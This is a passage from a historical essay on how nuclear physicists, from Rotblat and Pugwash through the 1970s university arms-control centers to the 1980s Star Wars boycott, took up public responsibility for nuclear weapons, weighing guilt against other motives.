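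In April Rotblat explained the physics of the bomb on BBC television. Rotblat (1998) recalls in *Bertrand Russell and the Pugwash Movement* that he accepted the official description of a two-stage bomb, in which a fission explosion sets off a much larger fusion explosion. Fusion leaves few long-lived radioactive products, while splitting uranium or plutonium leaves many. He therefore told viewers that the heat and blast were a thousand times greater than at Hiroshima but the radioactivity only slightly greater, which made it a "clean" bomb.

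A few months later he met Yasushi Nishiwaki, who had measured the radioactivity on the boat, and found from his figures that the fallout contained far more fission fragments than a small fission trigger could have produced. These fragments indicate how much of a bomb's energy came from fission.

Rotblat concluded that there must have been another stage. The common form of uranium, uranium-238, cannot sustain an explosion by itself, but the very fast neutrons from fusion can split it. If the builders had wrapped the fusion fuel in uranium-238, fusion would set off more fission, greatly increasing both the yield and the fallout. Japanese chemists had also found uranium-237 in the ash. This isotope forms when a fast neutron knocks another neutron out of uranium-238.

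A Soviet weapons report, secret at the time, supports his conclusion. Emanuel (1955), in *Regarding the Nature of the Fallout Path of the Hydrogen Bomb*, took Rotblat's estimate that the trigger had yielded half a megaton and estimated the fallout from the trigger alone. He scaled up the fallout from a 3-kiloton Soviet test, allowing for wind speed, cloud height and the width of the cloud's path, and compared the result with doses the American commission had published in February 1955.

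| Assumption about Bravo | Calculated dose at about 300 km |
|---|---|
| Only the trigger, 0.5 megatons, came from fission | 23 times smaller than observed |
| The whole yield, officially 14 megatons, came from fission | Close to observed |

Scaling up from 3 kilotons to 14 megatons multiplies the yield nearly five thousand times, so the agreement in the second row is partly luck. When Emanuel started from a larger Soviet thermonuclear test instead, he calculated doses about half those observed. An error of that size would make it impossible to work out the exact share of fission, but it could not explain a factor of 23. The check was largely independent of Rotblat's, because the doses did not come from the *Lucky Dragon*.

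Rotblat decided to publish after the American commission issued a statement implying that fallout from tests did not endanger health. He says the British government tried to stop him, but his paper came out in 1955 and the newspapers covered it. That May, John Cockcroft (1955), who ran Britain's atomic research establishment, wrote in *Radiological Hazards* that a hydrogen bomb produced 100 to 1,000 times as many radioactive products as an atomic bomb. The claim that the hydrogen bomb was clean had therefore lost an important official supporter. Lord Cherwell, who had been Churchill's wartime science adviser, still attacked Rotblat in the House of Lords for claiming that even small doses carry a risk of cancer.

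Rotblat wrote that he "felt badly about inadvertently misinforming the British public". He was not to blame, because he had repeated the official description in good faith, but he felt responsible, and this led him directly to inform the public.

### From the manifesto to Pugwash

Rotblat shared his findings with the philosopher Bertrand Russell, whom he had met through the television program. Russell warned of thermonuclear war in a BBC radio broadcast on December 23, 1954, and then asked eminent scientists to sign a statement. In April 1955, on a flight from Rome to Paris, he heard the captain announce that Einstein had died. Russell feared that the project would collapse without Einstein, but a letter with Einstein's signature was waiting at his hotel.

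The Russell-Einstein Manifesto, which Russell read to reporters in London on July 9, asked readers to think of themselves as members of a species in danger rather than of a nation or a creed. It called on scientists to meet and discuss how to avert the danger. Russell had looked for signers from both the left and the right, and they ranged from Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French communist, to Bridgman.

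Rotblat (2001), in *The Early Days of Pugwash*, recalls that he chaired the press conference because he was the only one of the eleven signers who had worked on the Manhattan Project. Bridgman had in fact also made measurements for Los Alamos, but the other nine had done no work on the bomb. Einstein did regret his letter to Roosevelt. The chemist Linus Pauling, another signer, noted after a visit in November 1954 that Einstein had called it the one great mistake of his life, but had added that the danger of a German bomb gave it some justification. For most of the others, fear of a war and a sense of duty to warn people about it explain signing better than guilt does.

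Rotblat and Eugene Rabinowitch had already been planning an international conference. They had waited because it would be of little use without Soviet scientists, who had almost no contact with the West until Stalin died in 1953. The first meeting was to take place in New Delhi in December 1956, but Russell canceled it after the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. The organizers then remembered that the industrialist Cyrus Eaton had offered to pay for a meeting in his birthplace, the village of Pugwash in Nova Scotia.

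Twenty-two scientists from ten countries met there in July 1957, including delegates from the United States, the Soviet Union and China. About 70 percent were physicists, and several had worked on the Manhattan Project. They discussed radiation hazards, the control of nuclear energy and the responsibility of scientists. Rotblat had thought the meeting would probably break up in disagreement. The Western and Soviet scientists seemed at first to disagree about the size of the radiation hazard, but they found they had only approached the calculation differently and soon agreed on a report.

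### How the private meetings worked

People attended the Pugwash conferences as individuals, even if they advised governments, and reporters stayed out of most sessions. A participant could therefore try out a half-formed idea without committing his country to it. Diplomats now call such talks "Track 2", and *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* (Gronlund, 2023) describes the Pugwash conferences as the first modern example.

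The organizers chose this privacy deliberately. In December 1957 Russell wanted large meetings addressed to the world, while Szilard argued fiercely for very small ones aimed at governments. Rotblat wrote in 1998 that a narrow vote made the small meetings the main activity, but in 2001 he described an agreement, reached after two days of heated debate, to alternate small meetings with broader conferences. Either way, large public meetings became rare. Russell put his energy into the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, a British mass movement, and Rotblat resigned from its executive committee after about a month to concentrate on Pugwash.

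Rotblat credited the trust between the two sides to the scientific habit of judging by facts, but that is only part of the explanation, since people from closed states needed permission to attend. At the first conference a Soviet interpreter, Vladimir Pavlichenko, added party propaganda to a statement by Alexander Topchiev, the head of his group. Rabinowitch, who had grown up speaking Russian, told the interpreter that this was not quite what Topchiev had said and gave the correct translation.

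In 1960 Topchiev formally invited Pugwash to send delegates to a disarmament congress in Moscow. Rotblat opposed the proposal as a propaganda exercise and defeated it, and Topchiev privately thanked him. Western governments at first suspected Pugwash of serving Moscow, then tried to influence it themselves. A British Foreign Office official complained of how hard it was "to get Prof Rotblat to pay any attention to what we think".

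The scientists gave up public pressure to gain access to influential people, many of whom would not have come to a rally. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, Rotblat said that Pugwash groups could often agree well before governments did, and that their results were then used in official negotiations. This private influence is hard to verify, and most of the testimony comes from people who took part.

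### Pauling, the Göttingen physicists and Szilard

Other scientists kept appealing to the public. In May 1957 Pauling, who had not worked on the atomic bomb, began collecting scientists' signatures on an appeal for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests. About 2,000 Americans signed within two weeks, according to Gronlund, and the total reached 11,000 worldwide within months. Pauling took the appeal to the United Nations in January 1958. Einstein had died two years before the appeal began, so Gronlund may be thinking of the manifesto when she counts him among the American signers.

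The appeal argued that every test added to the radiation reaching people everywhere, and that scientists knew the dangers and so had "a special responsibility to make those dangers known". This is nearly the plainest statement of the duty to inform, and a biologist who had never seen a reactor could sign it. Organizing the appeal was riskier than signing it. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee demanded the names of people who had helped Pauling gather signatures, and he refused to give them.

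Eighteen West German nuclear scientists made a more personal commitment on April 12, 1957, when they promised in the Göttingen declaration not to take part in making, testing or using nuclear weapons. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer wanted these weapons for the army, and had compared the smaller ones to improved artillery. The scientists replied that each of these "tactical" weapons could destroy as much as the Hiroshima bomb. They thought a small country like theirs would be safer without nuclear weapons of any kind. They accepted that fear of hydrogen bombs was helping to keep the peace, but did not trust that to last.

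Several signers of the Göttingen Declaration, including Werner Heisenberg and Otto Hahn, had worked on Germany's wartime uranium project, and Hahn had helped to discover fission. When British officers told him about Hiroshima in August 1945, he said he felt personally responsible for the deaths, although he had not built the bomb. The declaration was more restrained. It said that the signers' work made them responsible for its possible consequences, so they could not stay silent. The West German parliament still voted in 1958 to equip the army to carry nuclear weapons, with the warheads under American control, but the government never built its own bomb.

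Szilard usually refused to sign public statements, including the one at Pugwash, and eventually decided that elections mattered more. In 1962 he founded a group that became the Council for a Livable World. He asked supporters to give about 2 percent of their income to candidates for Congress who favored arms control. The council concentrated on the Senate because it votes on treaties and because a modest sum goes further in a small state. One of its first candidates was George McGovern of South Dakota, who won that November by 597 votes. In a race that close, money may well have made the difference, but so may almost any other factor.

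### How much the scientists contributed to the treaty of 1963

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on August 5, 1963. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. Rotblat called the treaty one of Pugwash's first achievements. He cited Solly Zuckerman, who had been the British government's chief scientific adviser and was directly involved in the talks. Zuckerman said that pressure from Pugwash "played a real part in pushing us along". He was well placed to know, but he was speaking nearly thirty years later, and Pugwash's influence may have been small.

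As a presidential adviser, Bethe pressed for a study of whether a test ban could be verified, and he chaired the committee that carried it out. In 1958 he went to Geneva, where American, British and Soviet experts examined how to detect tests. The original aim was to ban every test above a few kilotons. Then Teller and his associates worked out that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity would reduce the shaking of the surrounding rock by a factor of up to 70. Bethe was skeptical, but he did the calculation himself and found that they were right in principle. In 1960 he argued that insisting on complete security could make the country less secure, but the possibility of cheating gave opponents of a ban a strong argument.

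Pugwash's best-documented contribution concerned the same problem. At its London conference in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested placing sealed, automatic earthquake recorders in each other's countries. In December, Khrushchev offered to accept three of them, which suggests that the idea had reached him. But the governments could not agree on how many on-site inspections to allow, and they left underground tests out of the treaty.

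The treaty looks much more like a response to fallout than to the arms race. It moved tests out of the air people breathed but let weapons development continue, and it needed no inspectors because each side could already detect the other's atmospheric tests from outside its territory. Pauling and Bethe had both wanted more. The timing suggests that politics mattered too. Governments kept testing for eight years after Rotblat's paper, apart from a pause that began in 1958 and that the Soviet Union ended in 1961. They reached agreement in less than two weeks of talks, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev.

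But scientists helped to inform the public's fear of fallout. People cannot see or feel a small dose of radiation, and they depended on Rotblat, Pauling and others to learn that official reassurances were incomplete. The *Lucky Dragon* was front-page news before Rotblat had seen any data from it, and tens of millions of Japanese signed petitions against hydrogen bombs. The scientists did not start this alarm, but they made it harder for governments to dismiss. The diplomacy after the Cuban missile crisis probably mattered most for when the treaty came, while fear of fallout mattered more for what it banned.

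The Senate approved the treaty in September by 80 votes to 19, fourteen more than it needed, so McGovern's vote was not decisive. Garwin and Gottfried conclude that the treaty did little to slow the arms race. Testing continued underground, and much of the public lost interest in a complete ban once the fallout stopped.

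## The university centers and their founders' motives, 1968 to 1983

Physicists came back into public view a few years after the test ban treaty, in a dispute over whether the United States could shoot down Soviet missiles. Over the next fifteen years, several American universities set up centers where scientists studied weapons policy, taught it, and published openly. One of the founders, the physicist Bernard Feld of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had helped to build the bomb and said he was atoning for it. The other founders who explained their motives gave reasons other than guilt over Hiroshima. Frank von Hippel of Princeton, who left the fullest account, was seven years old when the war ended.

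### The fight over missile defense

In 1967 President Johnson's science advisers told him that an effective defense against ballistic missiles was not feasible. He ordered a system called Sentinel anyway, because Richard Nixon was claiming, as the presidential election approached, that the Soviet Union had pulled ahead. The advisers had reported in secret, so Sentinel's opponents could not quote them. Von Hippel and Kurokawa give this account in *Citizen Scientist*, a long interview about von Hippel's career.

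Hans Bethe decided to argue in public instead. He had advised the government for years and had seldom criticized it openly since joining the hydrogen bomb project. In March 1968, *Scientific American* published an article he wrote with Richard Garwin, a student of Fermi's who at 23 had turned Teller and Ulam's idea for the hydrogen bomb into a working design.

In Columbia University's *Frank von Hippel Oral History*, von Hippel recalls that critics of missile defense argued in those years that an attacker could easily fool it or, failing that, overwhelm it. Above the atmosphere there is no air to slow light objects, so a balloon travels alongside a real warhead and the defenders may have to shoot at both. An attacker could overwhelm a defense by building more warheads than it has interceptors. Each side would expect the other to do this, so even a defense that didn't work could speed up the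 arms race.

Jack Ruina, an MIT professor who had run the Pentagon's advanced research agency, made this last point to Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference in India in 1964. They protested that a defense threatened nobody, the physicist Kosta Tsipis recalls in MIT's *Putting the Genie Back in the Bottle*.

Von Hippel says Bethe and Garwin's 1968 article encouraged many physicists to campaign against the interceptors that the Army was planning for their areas. Bethe and Garwin were hard to dismiss because they knew the secret debate from the inside, and their article finally gave people without a security clearance something to cite. Von Hippel, then a young assistant professor at Stanford, was excited to find a public question on which his training in physics was useful. He and a colleague, Martin Perl, gave a talk to about twenty people in a huge high school auditorium. The folk singer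 Joan Baez, who was in the audience, asked why physicists didn't just stop doing this.

The Army helped its opponents by choosing to put interceptors with nuclear warheads of up to five megatons in the suburbs of big cities. By 1972 the opposition had forced the Nixon administration to abandon a nationwide defense and sign the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each side only a token defense. Suburban residents probably objected more to having warheads nearby than to the problem of decoys, so it is hard to say how much of this outcome was due to the physicists.

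Bethe and Garwin thought Sentinel was a mistake, and Johnson had already heard the objections in private and ignored them. That was reason enough to write their article, whether or not they felt guilty about the bomb.

### The Union of Concerned Scientists

On March 4, 1969, scientists at MIT stopped their research to protest the Vietnam War and the government's use of scientific knowledge. Between thirty and fifty universities across the country took part, according to *Feld, Bernard Taub, 1919-*, SNAC's archival biography of Feld, who helped organize the protest. The new Union of Concerned Scientists was the main sponsor. Tsipis names the physicist Henry Kendall and the biologist Salvador Luria among the Union's founders, and says it grew out of anger at MIT's Draper Laboratory, which was working for the Air Force during the war.

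The Union must have existed before the fight over reactor safety, because it had already sponsored a protest, though von Hippel remembers Kendall founding it after the fight. The reactor fight brought the Union an early success. Kendall and Dan Ford, a graduate student in economics at Harvard, took part in a public hearing on a nuclear plant proposed for the Massachusetts coast. They discovered that the Atomic Energy Commission was ignoring its own experts' doubts about the emergency cooling of reactors, and told the public.

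The scientists who stopped work in March 1969 may well have felt guilty, but about the Vietnam War rather than the atomic bomb. They were troubled by their own universities' military work at the time, and most of their students had been born after Hiroshima.

### Who founded the centers

The table shows what the founders did during the war and the reasons they gave for starting the centers. Parentheses mark physicists at the same university who worked on arms control but may have had no part in founding the center. A blank cell means the information is unconfirmed.

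| Center | Year | Founders | Wartime role | Stated motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell: Peace Studies Program | 1970 | Franklin Long (Hans Bethe, Kurt Gottfried) | Bethe: head of theory at Los Alamos | |
| Harvard: Program for Science and International Affairs | 1973 | Paul Doty | Experiments on isotope separation as a graduate student | Universities taught no courses on arms control |
| Princeton: Program on Science and Global Security | 1974 | Harold Feiveson, Frank von Hippel | Von Hippel: none, born in 1937 | Von Hippel: the Vietnam War and the misuse of science advice |
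| MIT: Defense and Arms Control Studies Program | 1976 | Jack Ruina, George Rathjens | | |
| MIT: Program in Science and Technology for International Security | 1978 | Bernard Feld, Kosta Tsipis, Herman Feshbach | Feld: Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos | Feld: to atone for his part in the bomb |
| Stanford: now the Center for International Security and Cooperation | | John Lewis (Wolfgang Panofsky, Sidney Drell) | Panofsky: Manhattan Project, as von Hippel remembers it | |
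| University of California | | Herbert York | | |

Harvard Gazette's *Paul Doty, 91, founder of Belfer Center* (2011) dates Doty's founding of the Harvard center to 1974, while the center's own history dates its predecessor program to 1973. The student journalist Michael Kendall still called the center "proposed" in 1977, in *A $4 Million Vote of Confidence*, so 1973 is the better date for the start of the work. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Worriers and Optimists* gives 1974 as the starting date at Princeton.

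The table lists a statement of remorse only for Feld. This is weaker evidence than it appears that the other founders felt none, because the table has blanks and people don't usually express remorse in grant applications. The others' activities just before they founded their centers are more informative.

Harvard Kennedy School's *Inside Kennedy School's Long Fight* says that Doty, a biochemist, was motivated by the Russell-Einstein manifesto of 1955, which was about hydrogen bombs. As a graduate student at Columbia, he had also experimented with isotope separation, the central problem in enriching uranium. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *Paul Doty* mentions this in the same sentence as his later work to prevent nuclear war, which could suggest that he felt guilt. By the early 1970s he had a more practical worry, that the experts of his own generation would soon retire and universities were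 training nobody to replace them. This is close to the duty to inform, except that Doty wanted to pass his knowledge on to students as well as to officials.

Long, a chemist, had served on Eisenhower's Science Advisory Committee and helped run the government's arms control agency in the early 1960s. In the late 1960s he was in line to direct the National Science Foundation, until Nixon rejected him for opposing missile defense. He founded the Cornell program soon afterwards, and its first research project studied the American bombing of Indochina. The sources for these facts don't include a statement of his motives, but the facts suggest that he had fallen out with the government over missile defense and Vietnam.

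John Lewis, a China specialist, had worked against the Vietnam War at Cornell before he moved to Stanford in 1969. His two best-known physicist colleagues there, Panofsky and Drell, advised the government on arms control.

### Bernard Feld and the "original sin"

Feld was a graduate student at Columbia in 1939, paying his way as a teaching assistant, when Fermi arrived from Italy and news of fission reached the department. He assisted Fermi and Szilard with early chain-reaction experiments, and in 1941 he left his doctorate unfinished to follow them to Chicago. From there he went to Oak Ridge and then to Los Alamos, where he was assistant leader of a group working on critical assemblies, which are arrangements of bomb fuel on the edge of a self-sustaining chain reaction. Philip Morrison wrote in Feld's obituary, published in the American Institute of Physics' *In Brief*, that Feld helped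 to wire the bomb for the Trinity test. Feld was 25 by then, and few people had been involved for so long.

MIT appointed him in 1946, but before he started teaching he spent six months in Washington lobbying against military control of atomic energy. In 1960 he directed a summer study of arms control with about fifty scientists, engineers and social scientists, and he wrote about how inspectors might detect forbidden military projects. He was president of the Council for a Livable World for eleven years, ran the Pugwash conferences after Rotblat, and became editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1976. In 1978 he started the MIT program with Tsipis and Feshbach.

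According to MIT News' *Professor Bernard Feld dies at 73*, Feld told an audience in New Hampshire in 1981 that he had been involved in "the original sin". He said, "I've spent the rest of my life trying to atone for it." None of the other founders in the table is known to have said anything similar.

People atone for wrongs, so this sounds like guilt in the strict sense. "Original sin" is more ambiguous, because in Christian teaching people are born with it. Feld may have meant a stain that he shared with all the physicists, much as Oppenheimer had. In the same talk he said that using a nuclear weapon was irrational and immoral, which would make the wrong the bombing of Hiroshima rather than the building of the bomb. He did not say whether he already thought so in 1945.

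Feld said this thirty-six years after the bombing, to people he was asking to help reverse the arms buildup. A repentant bomb builder makes a good speaker for that purpose, though this doesn't mean he was insincere. His conduct was broadly consistent with his words, since he began campaigning within months of Hiroshima and continued for the rest of his life. But many colleagues who expressed no guilt also went to Washington in 1945 and 1946. Feld's atonement also didn't rule out all military work, and until 1950 he was a consultant on an Air Force project to build a nuclear-powered aircraft.

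Morrison, who knew Feld well, instead wrote that Feld and Szilard shared "an enduring and passionate sense of responsibility for ending the nuclear threat". Morrison had never blamed himself for the bomb, so he may have attributed to Feld the motive he recognized in himself. Feld drafted an autobiography in the 1980s but never published it, and the drafts would be a good place to look for evidence of his motives. AIP's *Bernard Feld papers, 1943-1990* lists them.

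By 1978, when MIT got its center, Tsipis was back from four years as science director of a peace research institute in Stockholm, and the physics department was ready to accept arms control as part of its work. Tsipis gives most of the credit for the department's readiness to Feshbach, Victor Weisskopf and Jerome Wiesner, who had been Kennedy's science adviser. Feld's guilt may account for his whole career, but it does not explain the center's timing, since he had presumably felt much the same in 1958.

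### Frank von Hippel's route into policy

Von Hippel might seem to have inherited a sense of responsibility for the bomb from his grandfather, James Franck. His parents named him Franck Niels, after Franck and Niels Bohr. From 1962 to 1964 he did research at the University of Chicago, in a building that had the James Franck Institute's name over one of its two entrances. Franck, then in his early eighties, spent part of each year at the university.

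Yet Franck never discussed the Manhattan Project with von Hippel. He did tell him two stories that von Hippel connected with the project only later. In one, Szilard wanted to get his petition to the President without going through the Army, and Franck told him, "Your way may be cleverer, but I think mine is wiser." Szilard replied that he agreed with half of that. The other was a joke about military intelligence.

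On his first day at Chicago, a secretary asked him to list his publications. He had none, and she told him he had better start. The Cuban missile crisis began a month after he arrived. Other people were petrified, but by his own account he was "completely oblivious".

His family did influence him in one respect. As a student at Oxford, he had thought that if he became a famous physicist, like Bohr and Franck, people would listen to him about issues such as nuclear weapons. But this gave him a reason to stay in physics, which he did for another ten years.

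Von Hippel began to change course at Stanford, where he taught from 1966 to 1969. The other assistant professors elected him to a new faculty senate without asking him, which put him in the middle of the university's quarrel over the Vietnam War. Students occupied a laboratory that did secret research for the Army and invited the faculty in for tea and home-made cookies. The senate voted to ban secret research on campus. When the students learned that the work would move to an institute nearby, they occupied the building that housed the university president's office. Von Hippel got a call at three in the morning and arrived to find three busloads of sheriff's deputies outside and the students inside debating, under formal rules of order, whether to leave.

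Some of the students went on to break windows, but others asked how they could use their brains and set up workshops on public policy. One of them, the physics student Joel Primack, asked Drell why President Nixon's policies were so stupid when his advisers must be giving him good advice. Drell, one of those advisers, said he could not reveal the advice because it was all secret. Primack organized a workshop to find out why the advisory system did so little good, and asked von Hippel to help supervise it.

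In the summer of 1970 the two men wrote up cases in which secret advice had later become public. They concluded that the government sometimes used its scientific advisers to legitimize decisions it had made for political reasons. They recommended that advisers whose advice was being misused publicly correct the record. A journalist found their report at Stanford about six months later, and it ended up on the front page of the *National Enquirer*. Von Hippel heard that members of one White House advisory panel were told to resign if they were inclined to follow the recommendation.

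He had his own experience of officials who disliked discussion. In 1969, he and the physicist Charles Schwartz started a lunchtime seminar on science and social responsibility at a Berkeley laboratory. The auditorium door was chained shut when they arrived for the first talk, so they held the seminar on the grass. At the second, the door was chained again and the lawn sprinklers were on.

In a 1972 article in *Science*, Primack and von Hippel called their alternative "public-interest science". They took the idea from Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, who had shown that young lawyers could challenge companies and the government in court. Similarly, a scientist could analyze a technology from outside and publish the results for the press and Congress, and officials would then have to answer questions about them. Primack and von Hippel cited Kendall's work on reactors and the scientists who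 had sued to stop the use of the pesticide DDT on Long Island. Von Hippel noticed that some of the people doing this work had only just finished their doctorates, and he realized that he did not need to be famous to do it.

His chance came in 1974, when the American Physical Society reviewed the Atomic Energy Commission's draft study of reactor accidents. The commission's team had estimated about 300 cancer deaths from one kind of severe accident. Von Hippel did a rough calculation, using the standard assumption that cancer risk is proportional to dose, and estimated about 10,000. He found that the team had counted only the radiation people would receive on the first day. Most of the exposure would come later, in small doses to millions of people too far away to evacuate.

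The director of the commission's study warned that the society would be embarrassed if it printed the results, and the chairman of the review suggested that von Hippel publish them separately. Garwin, who was also on the panel, said he would be happy to join him. The chairman then decided to put the results in the report after all. Princeton hired von Hippel soon afterwards. Von Hippel thinks Garwin's offer may have made his new career possible.

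He says he changed direction because of the student protests, the Vietnam War and his anger at how governments treated scientific advice. In the Columbia interview he says the war also moved several of his Stanford students into public policy, and that "it certainly wasn't my influence". He was recalling events from about fifty years earlier, so his account is probably neater than what happened. But the 1970 report and the 1972 article, which he wrote at the time, support it because they are about secrecy and misused advice.

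Von Hippel also had a less noble reason for leaving particle physics. Cool (2021), in *A Scientist in the Public Square*, quotes him as saying that perhaps one particle physicist in a thousand was making important contributions, and he "wasn't going to be that one person". He concluded that the field would get on just as well without him. The replaceability excuse uses the same premise to justify carrying on, but since the premise can equally be a reason to leave, it doesn't excuse anyone by itself.

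### Ford's money

Foundation money is a much better explanation than guilt from 1945 for why so many centers appeared in the 1970s. In March 1973 the Ford Foundation set aside $4.5 million for research and teaching on international security and arms control. Harvard received $3 million and Cornell $400,000 over five years. MIT and an institute in Geneva were also among the first recipients, and Stanford got a similar grant at about the same time.

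Ford's president was McGeorge Bundy, a former Harvard dean who had been Kennedy's national security adviser. He shared Doty's fear that the wartime generation of experts would have no successors. He made the grants a personal priority and bypassed most of the foundation's usual procedures. According to Harvard legend, he and Doty sketched the plan on a napkin over a pitcher of martinis in Aspen, Colorado.

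Bundy had also played a leading part in expanding the Vietnam War. People who had turned against the government because of that war were therefore building a new academic field with money from him.

Ford also wanted the centers to last. In 1977 it gave Harvard another $4 million, partly as a permanent endowment. Henry Ford II had just left the foundation's board because he thought its projects showed no appreciation for capitalism. Kendall joked that Henry Ford could hardly object, since nuclear war would be bad for free enterprise. The next year the foundation offered Cornell an endowment of $500,000 if the university added $250,000.

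Money can't have been the original motive everywhere, since Cornell's program was three years old when Ford's first grant arrived. But the money turned a few professors' concern into salaried jobs. Harvard had eleven graduate and postdoctoral fellows in its first year of Ford support and more than 400 over the next quarter of a century, most of them too young to have had a role in the bomb to atone for.

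### How the founders' motives shaped the work

Some of the founders' motives clearly shaped their centers' work. Doty's center at Harvard trained fellows because he worried about successors, and von Hippel's at Princeton published its work because he distrusted secret advice. It is much harder to find anything in the centers' work that only guilt could have produced, since Feld's program at MIT did roughly what the others did.

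The university centers all relied on unclassified analysis, which critics could check. Physicists and political scientists at Cornell used open sources for their study of the air war in Indochina, published in 1972. They opposed the war, but their work was careful enough that American military academies later assigned the book to students.

At Princeton, Feiveson, von Hippel and Robert Williams challenged the Atomic Energy Commission's plan to run the world's power supply on breeder reactors. A breeder turns the common form of uranium into plutonium, which can fuel other reactors but can also be used in bombs. India had just tested a bomb, in 1974, using plutonium that it had separated with American help for supposedly peaceful purposes. The Princeton group's criticism helped provide the basis for President Carter's 1977 decision to try to shut down the American program, and Congress agreed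 five years later.

Glenn Seaborg, who had signed the Franck Report and felt obliged in 1945 to warn about the bomb, had been the chief promoter of this "plutonium economy." At a conference in 1982, he chaired a panel on which von Hippel, the grandson of his old supervisor, denounced breeder reactors. Seaborg was distressed and asked another panelist to tell the audience how well breeders were doing in France. Von Hippel has never understood why Seaborg did not worry more about plutonium. The exchange shows at least that a scientist's strong sense of duty in 1945 did not determine what he would consider dangerous thirty years later.

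The founders also taught. Feld gave an arms control seminar in the MIT physics department and helped set up policy seminars for undergraduates. According to Tsipis, the program's students included Matthew Bunn, who went on to work on nuclear security at Harvard, and Steve Fetter, who later worked in the White House. Primack and von Hippel's Stanford workshop had proposed giving Congress its own scientific advisers, and the first congressional science fellows started in 1973.

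Doty had been meeting Soviet scientists long before he had a center. He set up a Soviet-American study group in 1964, and the Nuclear Museum credits it with a valuable role in the negotiations for the missile defense treaty. The Soviet members at first said that defense was good and offense was bad, much as they had told Ruina, but the Americans slowly persuaded them otherwise.

Von Hippel first went to Moscow in 1983, as chairman of the Federation of American Scientists. President Reagan had announced a plan to shield the United States from missiles, soon known as Star Wars, and a group of Soviet scientists had written to ask whether their American colleagues still thought such defenses were useless. Evgeny Velikhov, who led the Soviet group, met the federation's officers at the airport wearing a Princeton tie. The federation had been boycotting the Soviet Union over its treatment of Andrei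 Sakharov, and its officers used the visit to ask for his release.

Two years later Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, and the Americans learned that Velikhov's group was advising him. Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests, and Velikhov suggested that a private group verify the pause. Von Hippel found one, and in July 1986 American seismologists flew to Kazakhstan with about 25 tons of equipment. Velikhov later said that when Gorbachev began to doubt whether his colleagues would allow the visit, he told Gorbachev that the Americans had already arrived.

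Scientists at the centers were also willing to contradict officials. Feld was especially proud of being on Nixon's enemies list. His MIT program published an article in 1979 arguing that particle beams would not work against missiles, and another in 1981 on lasers. When Reagan announced Star Wars, Tsipis wrote in *Playboy* that the President knew little about physics and understood less. *Princeton SPIA's Program on Science and Global Security Celebrates 50 Years* (2025) reports that Feiveson and von Hippel joined about a million people in New York's Central Park in 1982 to demand nuclear disarmament.

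That rally was part of the Nuclear Freeze movement, which wanted both superpowers to stop adding to their arsenals. Tsipis traces the idea to a weekly meeting in 1978 between himself, Feld and the Harvard chemist George Kistiakowsky, who had made the explosive lenses for the plutonium bomb. He recalls that one of them suggested a freeze, though he can't remember who, and that he mentioned it to Randall Forsberg, an MIT graduate student, who built the movement. He may be right, but his memory of arms control history is imprecise. He says Kennedy signed the test ban treaty about two weeks before the assassination, but the three governments had signed it in August. Tsipis himself says that such ideas are very common in academia, and that Forsberg was the one who acted on it.

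### Advisers and critics

The founders agreed about most of the dangers but disagreed about whether a scientist could do more good by advising the government or by criticizing it in public.

Doty preferred to advise. When Henry Kissinger, a Harvard colleague, became Nixon's national security adviser in 1969, Doty persuaded him to set up a small informal committee on nuclear weapons. It met with Kissinger every week to discuss missile defense, arms control agreements and missiles with several warheads. Unlike an article in *Scientific American*, such a group can change a negotiating position before it is announced.

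Von Hippel thought advisers gave up too much by keeping their advice secret. Officials can ignore secret advice without explaining themselves, and by the time a report leaks it is often too late to change the decision. One of his favorite examples was a huge underground test of a missile-defense warhead on the Alaskan island of Amchitka in 1971. The President's science advisers had worried that the test might set off an earthquake and a tsunami, and the government kept their report secret until a lawsuit forced its release three days before the explosion. The test went ahead and there was no tsunami, so the officials were right about the risk, but the people who would have been in the wave's path had little chance to judge it for themselves.

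Tsipis teased his colleagues Ruina and Rathjens as "Pentagon aficionados", but counted them as opponents of nuclear war. Gottfried (1999), in *Physicists in Politics*, sided with the critics and credited physicists' "public opposition" to the arms race with helping to set the national agenda.

Outside critics and government insiders needed each other. The critics of Sentinel had relied on an article by two insiders, and von Hippel's reactor estimates got into print because Garwin, a senior government adviser, defended them. Garwin tried to fill both roles, serving on the President's Science Advisory Committee while telling Congress what he thought, even when the White House disliked it. Nixon was furious, and abolished the committee in 1973.

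Von Hippel was willing to work inside the government on his own terms. In the summer of 1974, while he was at Los Alamos for the reactor study, the laboratory's director, Harold Agnew, offered him a job. Von Hippel said he would come if he could start an arms control group there, and Agnew did not mention the subject again. Von Hippel later spent sixteen months in the Clinton White House.

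## Physicists who did not build the bomb, 1983 to 2026

By May 1986 some 6,500 scientists had promised not to take money from President Reagan's "Star Wars" missile-defense program. Most were too young to have worked on the wartime bomb, and 2,800 were still graduate students. It is not obvious that people can inherit guilt, but if guilt over the bomb moved these scientists, they must have inherited it from the people who built it.

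### The boycott of Star Wars

The program's official name was the Strategic Defense Initiative, or SDI. Reagan hoped that lasers and interceptors on satellites would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Bethe and Garwin, who had argued against missile defense in 1968, did so again in *Scientific American* in October 1984, this time with Kurt Gottfried and Henry Kendall.

In 1985 the program began offering grants to university scientists. Lisbeth Gronlund, then a graduate student in physics at Cornell, later quoted the program's explanation that "this office is trying to sell something to Congress" and that a grant to somebody at MIT would give it something real to sell. In May she and David Wright, who had recently finished his doctorate at Cornell, started a campaign to refuse the money. They soon began working with John Kogut and Michael Weissman, two physicists at the University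 of Illinois who were circulating a document with a similar aim.

The American Physical Society (APS) has published an abridged text of the pledge. Signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds" and encouraged others to do the same. They could still do other military research. They argued that anyone who took part would lend their institution's name to a program "of dubious scientific validity" and help it win support in Congress. The published passages don't mention Hiroshima or the Manhattan Project. The signers were taking responsibility for what they themselves might do next, so they didn't need to inherit it from the physicists who built the bomb.

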